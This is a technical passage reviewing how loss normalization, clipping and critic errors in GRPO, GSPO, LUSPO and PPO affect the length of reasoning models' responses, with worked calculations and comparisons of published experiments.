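| Filtered-ISFT+ | About constant | About the same length as right answers | 53.6% |

Most of the growth in length came from wrong answers, and it occurred only when the model trained on them. Selection alone doesn't easily explain this, because if longer answers had succeeded more often, training only on right answers would also have favored them. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to spreading each response's advantage evenly over its tokens and dividing it by length.

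The experiment suggests that wrong answers contribute to the growth in length, but it does not establish that the divisor is responsible. None of the three runs kept the wrong answers while removing the divisor, so penalizing wrong answers could have produced the same curves without it. It is also unclear whether Filtered-ISFT+− used the divisor. The paper describes the weights as constant, and if its code did not divide by length, something else must have made responses longer in that run.

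Puzzle difficulty may also have contributed. By the end, the GRPO model failed on 29% of the test puzzles and the Filtered-ISFT+ model on 46%. The puzzles the GRPO model still failed were probably harder, which would raise the average length of its wrong answers even if its answer to each puzzle stayed the same length. Comparing the models on puzzles that both failed would remove much of this difference in difficulty.

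Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran a similar experiment with models that already wrote long responses. They calculated GRPO's advantages as usual and then removed either the right or the wrong answers before the update. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B with a limit of 8,192 tokens and evaluated each model with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. The drop in accuracy under the lower limit indicates how often a model needs more than 8,192 tokens to reach a right answer.

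| Training data | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | −9.6 | −10.4 | −16.0 | −12.9 |
| Wrong answers only | −5.3 | −4.8 | −3.9 | −0.8 |
| Right and wrong answers | −4.3 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −0.6 |
| Right answers only | −3.8 | −2.4 | −1.3 | −0.5 |

The numbers are changes in percentage points. In all four columns, of the three trained versions, models trained only on wrong answers lost the most points and those trained only on right answers lost the least. Dividing the loss by response length should produce this order, although some of the differences are tiny.

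Even the models trained only on wrong answers lost less than the models they started from. Training on failures therefore made these models depend less on very long responses, rather than making their responses ever longer. The token limit probably explains this, because an answer that ran past 8,192 tokens counted as wrong and was penalized. When answers are already long, the effect of the limit can outweigh that of the divisor, which reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Mu and colleagues report that their main findings are robust to GRPO's length bias, but those findings concern accuracy, not why length changed.

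*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller comparison, between an early GRPO checkpoint, after 100 steps, and a later one on 100 grade-school word problems. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens on average, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The growth in wrong answers is consistent with the effect of dividing the loss by response length, but the GRPO models in the paper solve more than 80% of such problems, so the average for wrong answers is probably based on 20 responses or fewer.

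### Right and wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Liu and colleagues also measured the lengths of right and wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. They excluded truncated responses and reported lengths in characters.

| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

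Right and wrong answers both grew about eightfold during training, so dividing the loss by length probably did not cause the growth by itself. If it had, wrong answers should have grown much more than right ones, which the division tends to shorten. Wrong answers were roughly 65% longer than right ones both before and after training, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this gap comes from differences in question difficulty.

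DeepSeek-R1-Zero also solved harder questions than the base model did, which would lengthen its average right answer, but this is unlikely to account for an eightfold increase. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's right answers were only about twice as long on AIME 2024 as on the easier MATH500.

Dividing by response length could still have contributed if habits the model learned in wrong answers, such as starting another check, spread to its right ones. But the lengthening effect of wrong answers would then have to exceed the shortening effect of right ones, which under the sequence-mean loss requires many short wrong answers. DeepSeek's code would also have to have divided by response length, which the formula published in *Nature* does not show.

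## Why removing the same division shortened answers in one study and lengthened them in another

When Liu and colleagues removed the division by response length from GRPO, as part of a variant called Dr. GRPO, their model's answers stopped growing late in training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* cancels the same division in a closely related algorithm, and answers came out longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, still follows the first result and recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without getting more accurate. The second result suggests that removing the division could lengthen those responses further.

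### GSPO and LUSPO

The second experiment starts from Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO. GRPO clips each token's probability ratio separately, while GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

Clipping then keeps or removes the whole response. GSPO was meant to stabilize training for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have especially noisy token ratios.

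The exponent $1/T_i$ divides each response's gradient by its length. At the start of a round, when every ratio is 1, GSPO and GRPO have the same gradient. LUSPO, the paper's new method, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. Its update at the start of a round therefore differs from Dr. GRPO's only by a constant factor and by the scaling with the standard deviation of the rewards.

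After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 2,611 tokens on the validation problems with GSPO and 3,940 with LUSPO. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model, averaged 6,757 with GSPO and 11,014 with LUSPO. These figures compare two trained versions of each model, so they do not show how much responses lengthened during training. Accuracy was also higher with LUSPO. The larger model scored 76.3% on AIME 2025 with LUSPO and 59.2% with GSPO.

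The paper considers the division's effects roughly balanced in GRPO, but argues that clipping upsets that balance in GSPO. GSPO clips whole responses, which discards far more tokens than clipping individual ones. The experiments also set a wider limit for right answers, which were clipped once their ratio rose by more than 0.25%, than for wrong answers, which were clipped once theirs fell by more than 0.2%. If clipping therefore removes more wrong answers than right ones, the right answers dominate the update, and the division favours the shorter right answers.

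A comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images and text, is evidence that clipping plays a role. When only the loss differed, GRPO made the model's responses longer and GSPO made them shorter. Both algorithms divide by response length, so the division alone cannot account for the difference. However, the paper does not report how many right and wrong answers were clipped, and those counts would test the explanation directly.

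The training problems also mattered. In the experiment described earlier, which used GSPO, this model's responses shrank when it trained only on visual problems, a set called ViRL39K, and grew once the team added mathematics problems. LUSPO's responses stayed stable in length on the visual problems and were longer than GSPO's on the mixture. The paper attributes the change between the two training sets to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics problems require. GSPO had the same division and clipping limits in both runs, so the direction of the change must also depend on the answers the model gives to its training problems.

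### Three ways to average the loss

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, write the three common losses as one formula. For a group of responses to one problem, training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i f_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for one token and $f_i$ is a weight for the response. The table gives $f_i$ for each loss, with $\bar T$ for the group's average length. It also gives the share of the group's total weight that falls on the longest answer when three answers have 200 tokens and one has 1,000.

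| Loss | Example | $f_i$ | Weight on the 1,000-token answer | Group's total weight if all its answers double in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | GRPO | $\bar T/T_i$ | 25% | Unchanged |
| Token-mean | DAPO | 1 | 62.5% | Unchanged |
| Constant-divisor | Dr. GRPO | $\bar T$ | 62.5% | Doubles |

Within a single group, the token-mean and constant-divisor losses differ only in update size, so they push length in the same direction. Wang and colleagues left Dr. GRPO out of their experiments for this reason. The two losses can differ across groups because a constant divisor gives more weight to problems with long answers.

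ByteDance and Tsinghua adopted the token-mean loss in DAPO because the sequence mean gives too little weight to the tokens in long responses. As a result, a model learns too little from good long reasoning, and training doesn't discourage repetition and gibberish enough in bad long responses. Because this argument applies to both good and bad responses, it can't be used to predict whether average length will rise or fall.

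Wang and colleagues compared GRPO's sequence mean with DAPO's token mean on three Qwen2.5 base models, using about 8,500 of the harder MATH problems and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The choice of mean made little difference to length. With Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO's responses peaked near 950 tokens in the first few steps and then settled at 680 to 700, while the token mean gave 660 to 690. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points at every model size.

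The paper's own method, λ-GRPO, learns the weighting during training. An exponent, $\lambda$, gives more weight to long responses when positive and to short ones when negative. At zero, the method is the same as the token mean. λ-GRPO raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 1.9 points over GRPO, with responses about as long as the token mean's. The optimizer adjusts $\lambda$ to increase the same objective that trains the model, so $\lambda$ should become negative if long answers are mostly wrong. Its learned value is therefore a rough indicator of whether long or short answers succeed.

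### When wrong answers are longer than right ones

Under the token mean, longer responses also change the balance between right and wrong answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this sign-length coupling. They show that the token-mean objective for a group is proportional to

$$\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-$$

Here $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of the right and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the averages of their token terms without the advantage. If right answers average 500 tokens and wrong ones 1,500, the wrong answers get three times the total weight of the right ones, even though the advantages add up to zero.

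The sequence mean removes this imbalance but reduces the weight of each token in a long response. Balanced Aggregation avoids both effects. It averages separately over all the tokens of the right answers and all the tokens of the wrong answers, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of answers in each set.

Huang and colleagues describe sign-length coupling as a bias, but the plain policy gradient has the same property. The gradients of the token log-probabilities, summed over each response, average to zero over responses sampled from the policy. Long wrong answers therefore do not by themselves turn the expected update away from higher accuracy, though they can make individual updates less stable.

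The team trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks at the last step. Five of the benchmarks cover mathematics and reasoning, and one covers programming.

| Model and training problems | Sequence mean | Token mean | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
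| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Balanced Aggregation scored highest in three of the four settings, though it led by only 0.3 points in two of those three. Huang and colleagues conclude that the token mean suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose response lengths vary more, and that the sequence mean suits Qwen3-1.7B, which has a larger gap between right and wrong answers. The results only partly support this, since on DAPO-17k the token mean gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a slightly higher peak accuracy than the sequence mean but a lower final accuracy.

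The training curves also provide information about length that the paper does not discuss. At the start of a round every ratio is 1, so a group's token-mean loss, which training minimizes, is

$$-\frac{\sum_i A_iT_i}{\sum_i T_i}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,A)}{\bar T}$$

This is the length-correctness covariance with its sign reversed, divided by average length (and by the standard deviation of the rewards, when the algorithm scales advantages). Each group's advantages sum to zero, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot create it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token-mean loss oscillated far above zero on both training sets, so longer answers to the same problem were wrong more often during training, as in most of the finished models discussed earlier. The 2,048-token limit probably contributed, because answers that exceed it usually count as wrong.

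The covariance identity implies that responses in the token-mean runs should have become shorter. Huang and colleagues report accuracy and the spread of lengths, but not how average length changed under each loss, so their results do not test this prediction.

### A calculation with four answers

Han and colleagues describe GRPO as a "faithful amplifier" of the relationship between correctness and length in a model's own answers. Their condition for growth assumes a token-mean loss. Under the sequence mean, the condition depends instead on average reciprocal lengths, as derived earlier. A small calculation shows when the two losses agree.

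This calculation uses the idealized model in which every position has the same stop probability, and it ignores clipping. Suppose a model gives two right answers of 200 tokens each and two wrong answers, one of 200 tokens and one of 1,000. The average is 400 tokens, so the stop probability is 1/400. Without scaling by the standard deviation, the advantage is +0.5 for each right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. Under a constant-divisor loss, an answer of $T$ tokens with advantage $A$ changes the stop token's logit by $A(1-T/400)$. The sequence mean multiplies that change by $400/T$, where the 400 makes both losses weight an answer of average length equally.

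| Answer | Change in the stop token's logit, constant divisor | Change, sequence mean |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | +0.75 | +0.30 |
| Average | +0.25 | +0.20 |

Both losses shorten answers by making stopping more likely, but the sequence mean has the weaker effect. If the long answer is right and the other three answers, one right and two wrong, have 200 tokens each, all the signs reverse. Both losses then lengthen answers, and the sequence mean again has the weaker effect. In these two groups, removing the division strengthens whichever trend the covariance produces.

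That rule does not hold for every group. The next table shows the proportional change in average length for six groups, on the same scale. The token mean gives the same values as the constant divisor, and the last column lists the values for Balanced Aggregation.

| Right answers (tokens) | Wrong answers (tokens) | Sequence mean | Constant divisor | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 200 and 1,000 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
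| 200 and 1,000 | 200 and 200 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 550 and 550 | 100 and 1,000 | +0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 550 and 550 | −0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 and 300 | 100 and 1,000 | +0.23 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 300 and 300 | −0.23 | +0.15 | +0.16 |

In the last four groups, the single 100-token answer dominates the sequence mean, so answers get longer if it is wrong and shorter if it is right.

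The third group matches the late phase of Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which GRPO's answers kept growing and Dr. GRPO's did not. The fourth resembles the visual problems in ViRL39K, where GSPO's answers shrank and LUSPO's stayed stable. The second fits the text models, whose answers grew faster with LUSPO than with GSPO. Both studies can therefore be right about the effect of the division if their models' right and wrong answers had different mixes of lengths.

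*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists are more likely to have a positive advantage. According to the paper, dividing by length gives each token in those lists extra weight, which pushes the model to report too few objects. Removing the division should therefore reduce the shortening, as in LUSPO's visual experiment.

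### Telling clipping from answer lengths

The idealized model can also produce the same pattern under LUSPO's explanation. Suppose the right answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and so do the wrong ones. If the update includes all four answers, neither loss changes the average length. If clipping removes both wrong answers, the sequence mean shortens answers at a rate of 0.51, while LUSPO's loss still leaves the average length unchanged. A collapse with GSPO and stable lengths with LUSPO therefore fit both explanations.

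The comparison between GRPO and GSPO on the visual model supports clipping as the explanation, at least for that collapse. Both algorithms have the same gradient before clipping, so a difference in answer lengths at the start cannot explain why one made responses longer and the other shorter. The mix of lengths could still explain why adding mathematics problems reversed GSPO's trend. For the text models, the evidence does not show which of the two explanations is right. If responses grew by selection, longer answers would have to be right more often, but in finished models they are usually right less often.

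Researchers could separate the two explanations by training with GSPO using only one update per batch. Every ratio would then be 1, so clipping would never remove an answer and GSPO would be the same algorithm as GRPO. The collapse on ViRL39K should disappear if clipping causes it, but continue if the division shortens answers because some right ones are very short. A second run could keep several updates per batch but adjust the clipping limits until they remove equal shares of right and wrong answers.

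Existing runs could also supply useful data. For each group with both right and wrong answers, developers would need to record:

- the average length of the right answers and of the wrong ones, which predicts the direction under LUSPO;
- the average reciprocal of length for each, which predicts the direction under GSPO without clipping;
- the number of right and wrong answers that clipping removes, and their lengths.

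Researchers could then recalculate the expected change in length with and without the clipped answers. If LUSPO's explanation is correct, the calculation should predict GSPO's shortening only when the clipped answers are excluded.

Another test would be to change which answers enter the update. *QLPO* (2026) tends to keep short right answers and long wrong ones, without changing their rewards. This makes the covariance more negative, so answers should get shorter even under a loss that does not divide by length. Favoring long right answers and short wrong ones should make answers longer. Running both selections with GSPO and LUSPO would show how much the division adds to an effect whose direction is already known.

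### Correct gradients and equal weights

In general, no choice of divisor lets a loss both follow the gradient of the success rate and give every response the same total weight. In an unbiased update, a 1,000-token answer contributes five times as many terms as a 200-token one. Dividing by length equalizes the total weights but changes the direction of the expected update.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues studied this conflict in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*, posted in July 2026. In *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, Schwab (2026) says they analyze when a correct gradient is compatible with length neutrality for different classes of policy, under explicit assumptions about what those policies can represent. Schwab instead asks whether the biased update still improves accuracy.

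It does not always. In Schwab's simplest example, a model chooses among three outcomes with separately adjustable scores:

| Outcome | Probability | Length (steps) | Advantage | Advantage divided by length | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10% | 100 | −0.9 | −0.009 | −0.0019 |
| Short success | 10% | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.0090 |
| Long success | 80% | 100 | +0.1 | +0.001 | −0.0071 |

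The division favors the short success so strongly that its probability rises mostly at the expense of the long success. The long success's score falls by more than the failure's, and the probability of failure goes up. With these probabilities, the reversal occurs whenever the two long outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. A difference in average length between right and wrong answers can't cause the reversal unless lengths also vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones, as they do in the last four groups of the earlier calculation.

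An update that lowers accuracy after one small step can still lead to higher accuracy by the end of training. Schwab also simulated a small decision process with short and long routes to success, matching the initial sizes of the updates with and without the division. After 512 attempts, average reward had fallen by 0.004 with the division and risen by 0.021 without it. After 8,192 attempts, reward was higher with the division (0.971) than without it (0.955). The same reversal occurred at half and twice the step size. Schwab built the simulation to produce the initial drop in reward and did not use a language model, so the result does not indicate which loss function is better for training one.

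## Credit assignment when most attempts fail

A response of several thousand tokens gets a single reward, at the end. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each token contributed to that reward. GRPO avoids the problem by giving every token in a response the same advantage. PPO usually gives each token its own advantage, and Fatemi and colleagues argue that the way it calculates them makes responses longer when most attempts fail.

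### How a reward reaches earlier tokens

PPO's second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from each point in a response. Let $V_t$ be its prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward for that token, which is zero until the last one. The residual is the change in the prediction plus any reward:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

No reward remains after the last token, so $V_{T+1}=0$ and the final residual is the reward minus the critic's last prediction. GAE adds up the residuals from a token onward and shrinks each by another factor of $\lambda$ per position:

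$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a four-token response is wrong and earns a reward of 0. The table gives its advantages for three values of $\lambda$.

| Token | Prediction before it | Residual | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.05 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
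| 4 (stop) | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction before that token. At $\lambda=0$ a token's advantage depends only on the next change in the prediction. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) used values in between to train simulated robots to run. A lower $\lambda$ makes the update less noisy but biases it if the critic's predictions are inaccurate.

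The final residual reaches a token $j$ positions earlier with weight $\lambda^j$. At the common setting of 0.95, that weight halves about every 14 tokens. At a distance of 100 tokens it is 0.006, which *VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance report on PPO for long reasoning, describes as effectively zero. For most tokens in a long response, the training signal therefore comes from changes in the critic's predictions, and almost none comes directly from the reward.

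### The theorem about PPO's loss

Fatemi and colleagues add up the advantages over a whole response. The final residual, $R$, enters them with weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on, which add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$ in a long response. They define the loss as the average advantage with its sign reversed. For $\lambda$ below 1 and a critic whose predictions barely change from token to token, this gives

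$$L_{\text{avg}} \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda=0.95$, the factor $1/(1-\lambda)$ is 20.

| Response length | Loss after a failure, R = −0.5 | Loss after a success, R = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 tokens | +0.001 | −0.001 |

Training minimizes the loss, which is lower for longer failed responses and for shorter successful ones. Fatemi and colleagues infer that PPO favours longer responses when the model fails and shorter ones when it succeeds. On their account, hard problems make a model write more, the extra text occasionally leads to a right answer, and training then reinforces that answer.

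The theorem includes an error term for changes in the critic's predictions. If a prediction can change by up to $\epsilon$ per token, the error can reach $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, and this bound does not shrink as responses get longer. At 10,000 tokens, changes of only 0.00005 per token would make the bound match the main term.

In practice, rises and falls in the prediction largely cancel. Adding up the advantages exactly gives

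$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat A_t = \frac{r - V_1 - \lambda \hat A_1}{1-\lambda}$$

where $r$ is the final reward. If the critic's predictions change smoothly, $\hat A_1$ is small, so the average advantage still shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. But its sign depends on the reward minus the critic's opening prediction, $r - V_1$, and the theorem instead uses the last prediction. A wrong answer has a negative total only if the critic expected something better at the start.

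### A lower loss is not a push toward length

During an update, the sampled responses and their advantages are fixed. The optimizer can change only token probabilities, so it cannot reduce the loss by lengthening an existing response. The theorem compares the losses of two responses, whereas the length of future responses depends on how the gradient changes the probability of stopping. A smaller loss for a long failure means only that its tokens receive a weaker penalty on average.

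The simplified model with a constant stop probability $h$ can supply the missing step. Suppose the critic predicts the same reward throughout a response. The stop token then has an advantage of $R$, and a token $j$ positions earlier has $\lambda^j R$. Without division by length, the update changes the stop token's logit in proportion to

$$R\left[(1-h) - h\left(\lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{T-1}\right)\right]$$

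The table gives this change for failed responses with $R=-0.5$, from a model that averages 1,000 tokens.

| Length of the failed response | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.45 | −0.49 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.49 |
| 10,000 tokens | +4.5 | −0.49 |

At $\lambda=1$, penalties on the continuing tokens offset the penalty on the stop token, as in the plain update. At $\lambda=0.95$, the stop token still receives the full penalty, but most continuing tokens receive almost none. Stopping then becomes less likely after every failure and more likely after every success. The direction of this effect agrees with Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion, but the reason is different.

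In this model, however, a high failure rate lengthens responses only when the critic is too optimistic. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. If the critic always predicts 0.1, each success has a residual of +0.9 and each failure −0.1, so one success offsets nine failures and the residuals average zero. If the critic predicts 0.3, they average −0.2 and responses get longer. If it predicts 0.05, they average +0.05 and responses get shorter.

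### Training on problems the model never solved

Fatemi and colleagues tested their argument by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench, chosen because the model consistently failed them even after extensive sampling. The reward was +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer, and it stayed at −0.5 throughout the run. With PPO at $\lambda=0.95$ and a limit of 20,000 tokens, responses got longer as the policy loss fell. The researchers call this "direct evidence" that minimizing the loss drives the growth.

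The two curves alone are weak evidence for that claim. Response length is in the denominator of the loss formula, so the loss would fall whatever caused the responses to lengthen. It would also fall if the critic learned to predict −0.5, because the residuals would shrink toward zero.

The run with a constant reward is more informative because its responses grew longer without a single right answer, so selection cannot explain the growth. The plain policy gradient averages zero when every response earns the same reward, so something else in the update must have lengthened the responses.

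An overly optimistic critic could have done so, since its predictions started near zero, well above −0.5. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on changes to the critic keeps its predictions between zero and the true return, so failures would still have negative residuals. Recording the critic's predictions during the run would test this. If they reached −0.5 at every token, the advantages would vanish and the growth should stop.

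Another test would be to repeat the run at $\lambda=1$, where errors in the critic no longer bias the average update. Fatemi and colleagues tried this on four OlympiadBench problems, but the critic's training targets began to grow exponentially at around step 100, while the reward stayed at −0.5. They attribute the instability to the choice of $\lambda$. However, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) shows that at $\lambda=1$ the target at every token equals the final reward, so the targets should also have stayed at −0.5. The growth must therefore have had another source, such as extra penalty terms in the reward, and the run can't be used to determine how $\lambda$ affects length.

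### A second phase on problems the model can solve

If training favours shorter responses when the model succeeds, then training on problems it can solve should shorten its responses. Fatemi and colleagues first tested this on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, which the starting model solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Responses got shorter as accuracy rose on all three, with both PPO and GRPO.

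The two harder sets do not fit the simplest version of the explanation. When 16% of the model's attempts are correct and all its answers are boxed, the average reward is −0.26, so a critic that starts near zero overestimates the reward and responses should get longer at first. The published curves average over 50 steps, which could hide a brief increase.

In the main experiment, Fatemi and colleagues continued PPO training for fewer than 60 steps on eight of the hardest MATH problems. They chose saved versions of the models that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy. The table compares these versions with the starting models.

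| Model and test | Length before | Length after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, MATH500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 7,847 | 2,936 | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6% | 53.1% |
| R1-Distill 7B, MATH500 | 3,718 | 2,041 | 92.9% | 90.3% |
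| R1-Distill 7B, AIME 2024 | 10,510 | 6,632 | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| R1-Distill 7B, AMC 2023 | 5,674 | 3,220 | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| R1-Distill 7B, MMLU-STEM | 1,093 | 701 | 50.7% | 58.1% |

Average length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Accuracy rose on MMLU-STEM but fell by 1 to 3 points on every mathematics test. Much of the text the models had been writing therefore added little to their accuracy.

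Responses can get shorter even without a fading reward. Fatemi and colleagues also trained with PPO at $\lambda=1$ on four solvable MATH problems, and responses still got shorter, though over many more steps. With GRPO on eight MATH problems, responses got shorter during the first half of training, before length and accuracy became unstable. Selection would have this effect because these models' right answers are usually much shorter than their wrong ones. The penalty of −1 for responses without a boxed answer also discourages any response that runs into the token limit.

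### When PPO shortened responses instead

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of reasoning in a set format, then trained it with PPO at $\lambda=0.95$. Right answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1. Once PPO began, responses became much shorter, the opposite of what Fatemi and colleagues' explanation predicts for a model that mostly fails. Accuracy on AIME also fell. In their comparison with an 8,000-token context, PPO scored 5.6% and GRPO 35.8%.

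They traced the collapse to the critic, which they had initialized from a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished responses, and this one tended to give unfinished text lower scores. The critic's predictions therefore rose as a response went on, and GAE turns a rising prediction into a positive advantage whether or not the answer is right. At $\lambda=0.95$, a steady rise of 0.001 per token adds about 0.02 to the advantage of tokens far from the end, which is twice the average penalty for the 1,000-token failure in the theorem's example.

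Yuan and colleagues found that the earliest tokens had the most positive advantages, and concluded that this led the model to write shorter responses. But reinforcing an early token makes that token more probable and doesn't directly make the model stop sooner, so the conclusion needs another step. Normalization could supply it, because many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage, which Qi and colleagues point out can turn small positive advantages negative. Tokens late in long responses would then have negative advantages, which would discourage the model from continuing at those points.

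A very pessimistic critic could also shorten responses. If its first prediction, $V_1$, is −3 and the wrong answer earns −1, then $r - V_1$ is +2. By the theorem's reasoning, the wrong answer would then count as a success and favour shorter responses.

Yuan and colleagues corrected the critic before starting PPO by sampling responses from a fixed policy and training the critic on the responses' final rewards. Response length then no longer collapsed during PPO. Because the rule for scoring answers stayed the same, this is good evidence that errors in a critic can change response length.

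They also compared values of $\lambda$ for the policy while training the critic at $\lambda=1$. Accuracy on AIME was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Letting the reward fade somewhat therefore helped the policy learn, even though the critic learned better without fading.

### Growth without a fading reward

Responses can also grow when the reward does not fade. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters using PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no KL penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Reward and response length rose at all four sizes.

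At $\lambda=1$, the final reward reaches every token at full strength, so uneven penalties on stop tokens cannot explain this growth. Unsolved problems are also an unlikely cause, because Hu and colleagues had used a language model to filter out those with a pass rate of zero. Selection could explain the growth, and so could the division by response length that Liu and colleagues found in the project's code.

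In the 7-billion-parameter run, reward and length both began to rise faster around step 680. Correct responses containing words such as "wait" or "recheck" were longer than the average response throughout training. This difference in length is weak evidence for selection, because a response with an extra check is usually longer and the average covers many different problems.

Hu and colleagues also compared $\lambda=1$ with $\lambda=0.95$. At 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled near 0.8. At 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable instead of showing the steady extra growth that Fatemi and colleagues' argument would predict while most attempts fail.

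Their advice on $\lambda$ also conflicts, since Fatemi and colleagues recommend values below 1 for stability. Experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest why. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the models Fatemi and colleagues used, on 1,460 problems it could already solve. With PPO's usual clipping, the reward collapsed even at $\lambda=1$. A different clipping rule stabilized training. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 then made it unstable again, and restricting the critic's predictions to between 0 and 1 restored stability. The best value of $\lambda$ therefore depends on the critic and the clipping rule.

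#### Adjusting λ to response length

More recent PPO systems often set $\lambda$ separately for each response. *VAPO* uses $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, where $\alpha$ is a constant, so the reward fades more slowly in longer responses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, calculate that the actual outcome then has a weight of about 14% at the first token of a long response when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and about 51% when $\alpha$ is 1.5.

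This rule removes response length from Fatemi and colleagues' formula, because $1/(1-\lambda)$ becomes $\alpha T$ and the two factors of $T$ cancel. With Qi and colleagues' value of $\alpha=0.4$, a failure with $R=-0.5$ has a loss of about 0.18 at any length. In the constant-stop model, however, such failures still make stopping less likely, and the average effect is about two-thirds as strong as at $\lambda=0.95$.

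The two arguments therefore lead to different predictions for a model that never succeeds and has a critic that stays too optimistic. Under the adaptive rule, its responses should stop lengthening if the value of the loss drives growth, but continue to lengthen if the gradient on the stop token drives it.

### What failure does in GRPO

Fatemi and colleagues prove a separate theorem for GRPO, which has no critic and no $\lambda$. Lowering the probability of a response's stop token lowers the loss if the response has a negative advantage, and raising it lowers the loss if the advantage is positive. Unlike the PPO theorem, this one concerns a quantity the optimizer can change, the stop token's probability.

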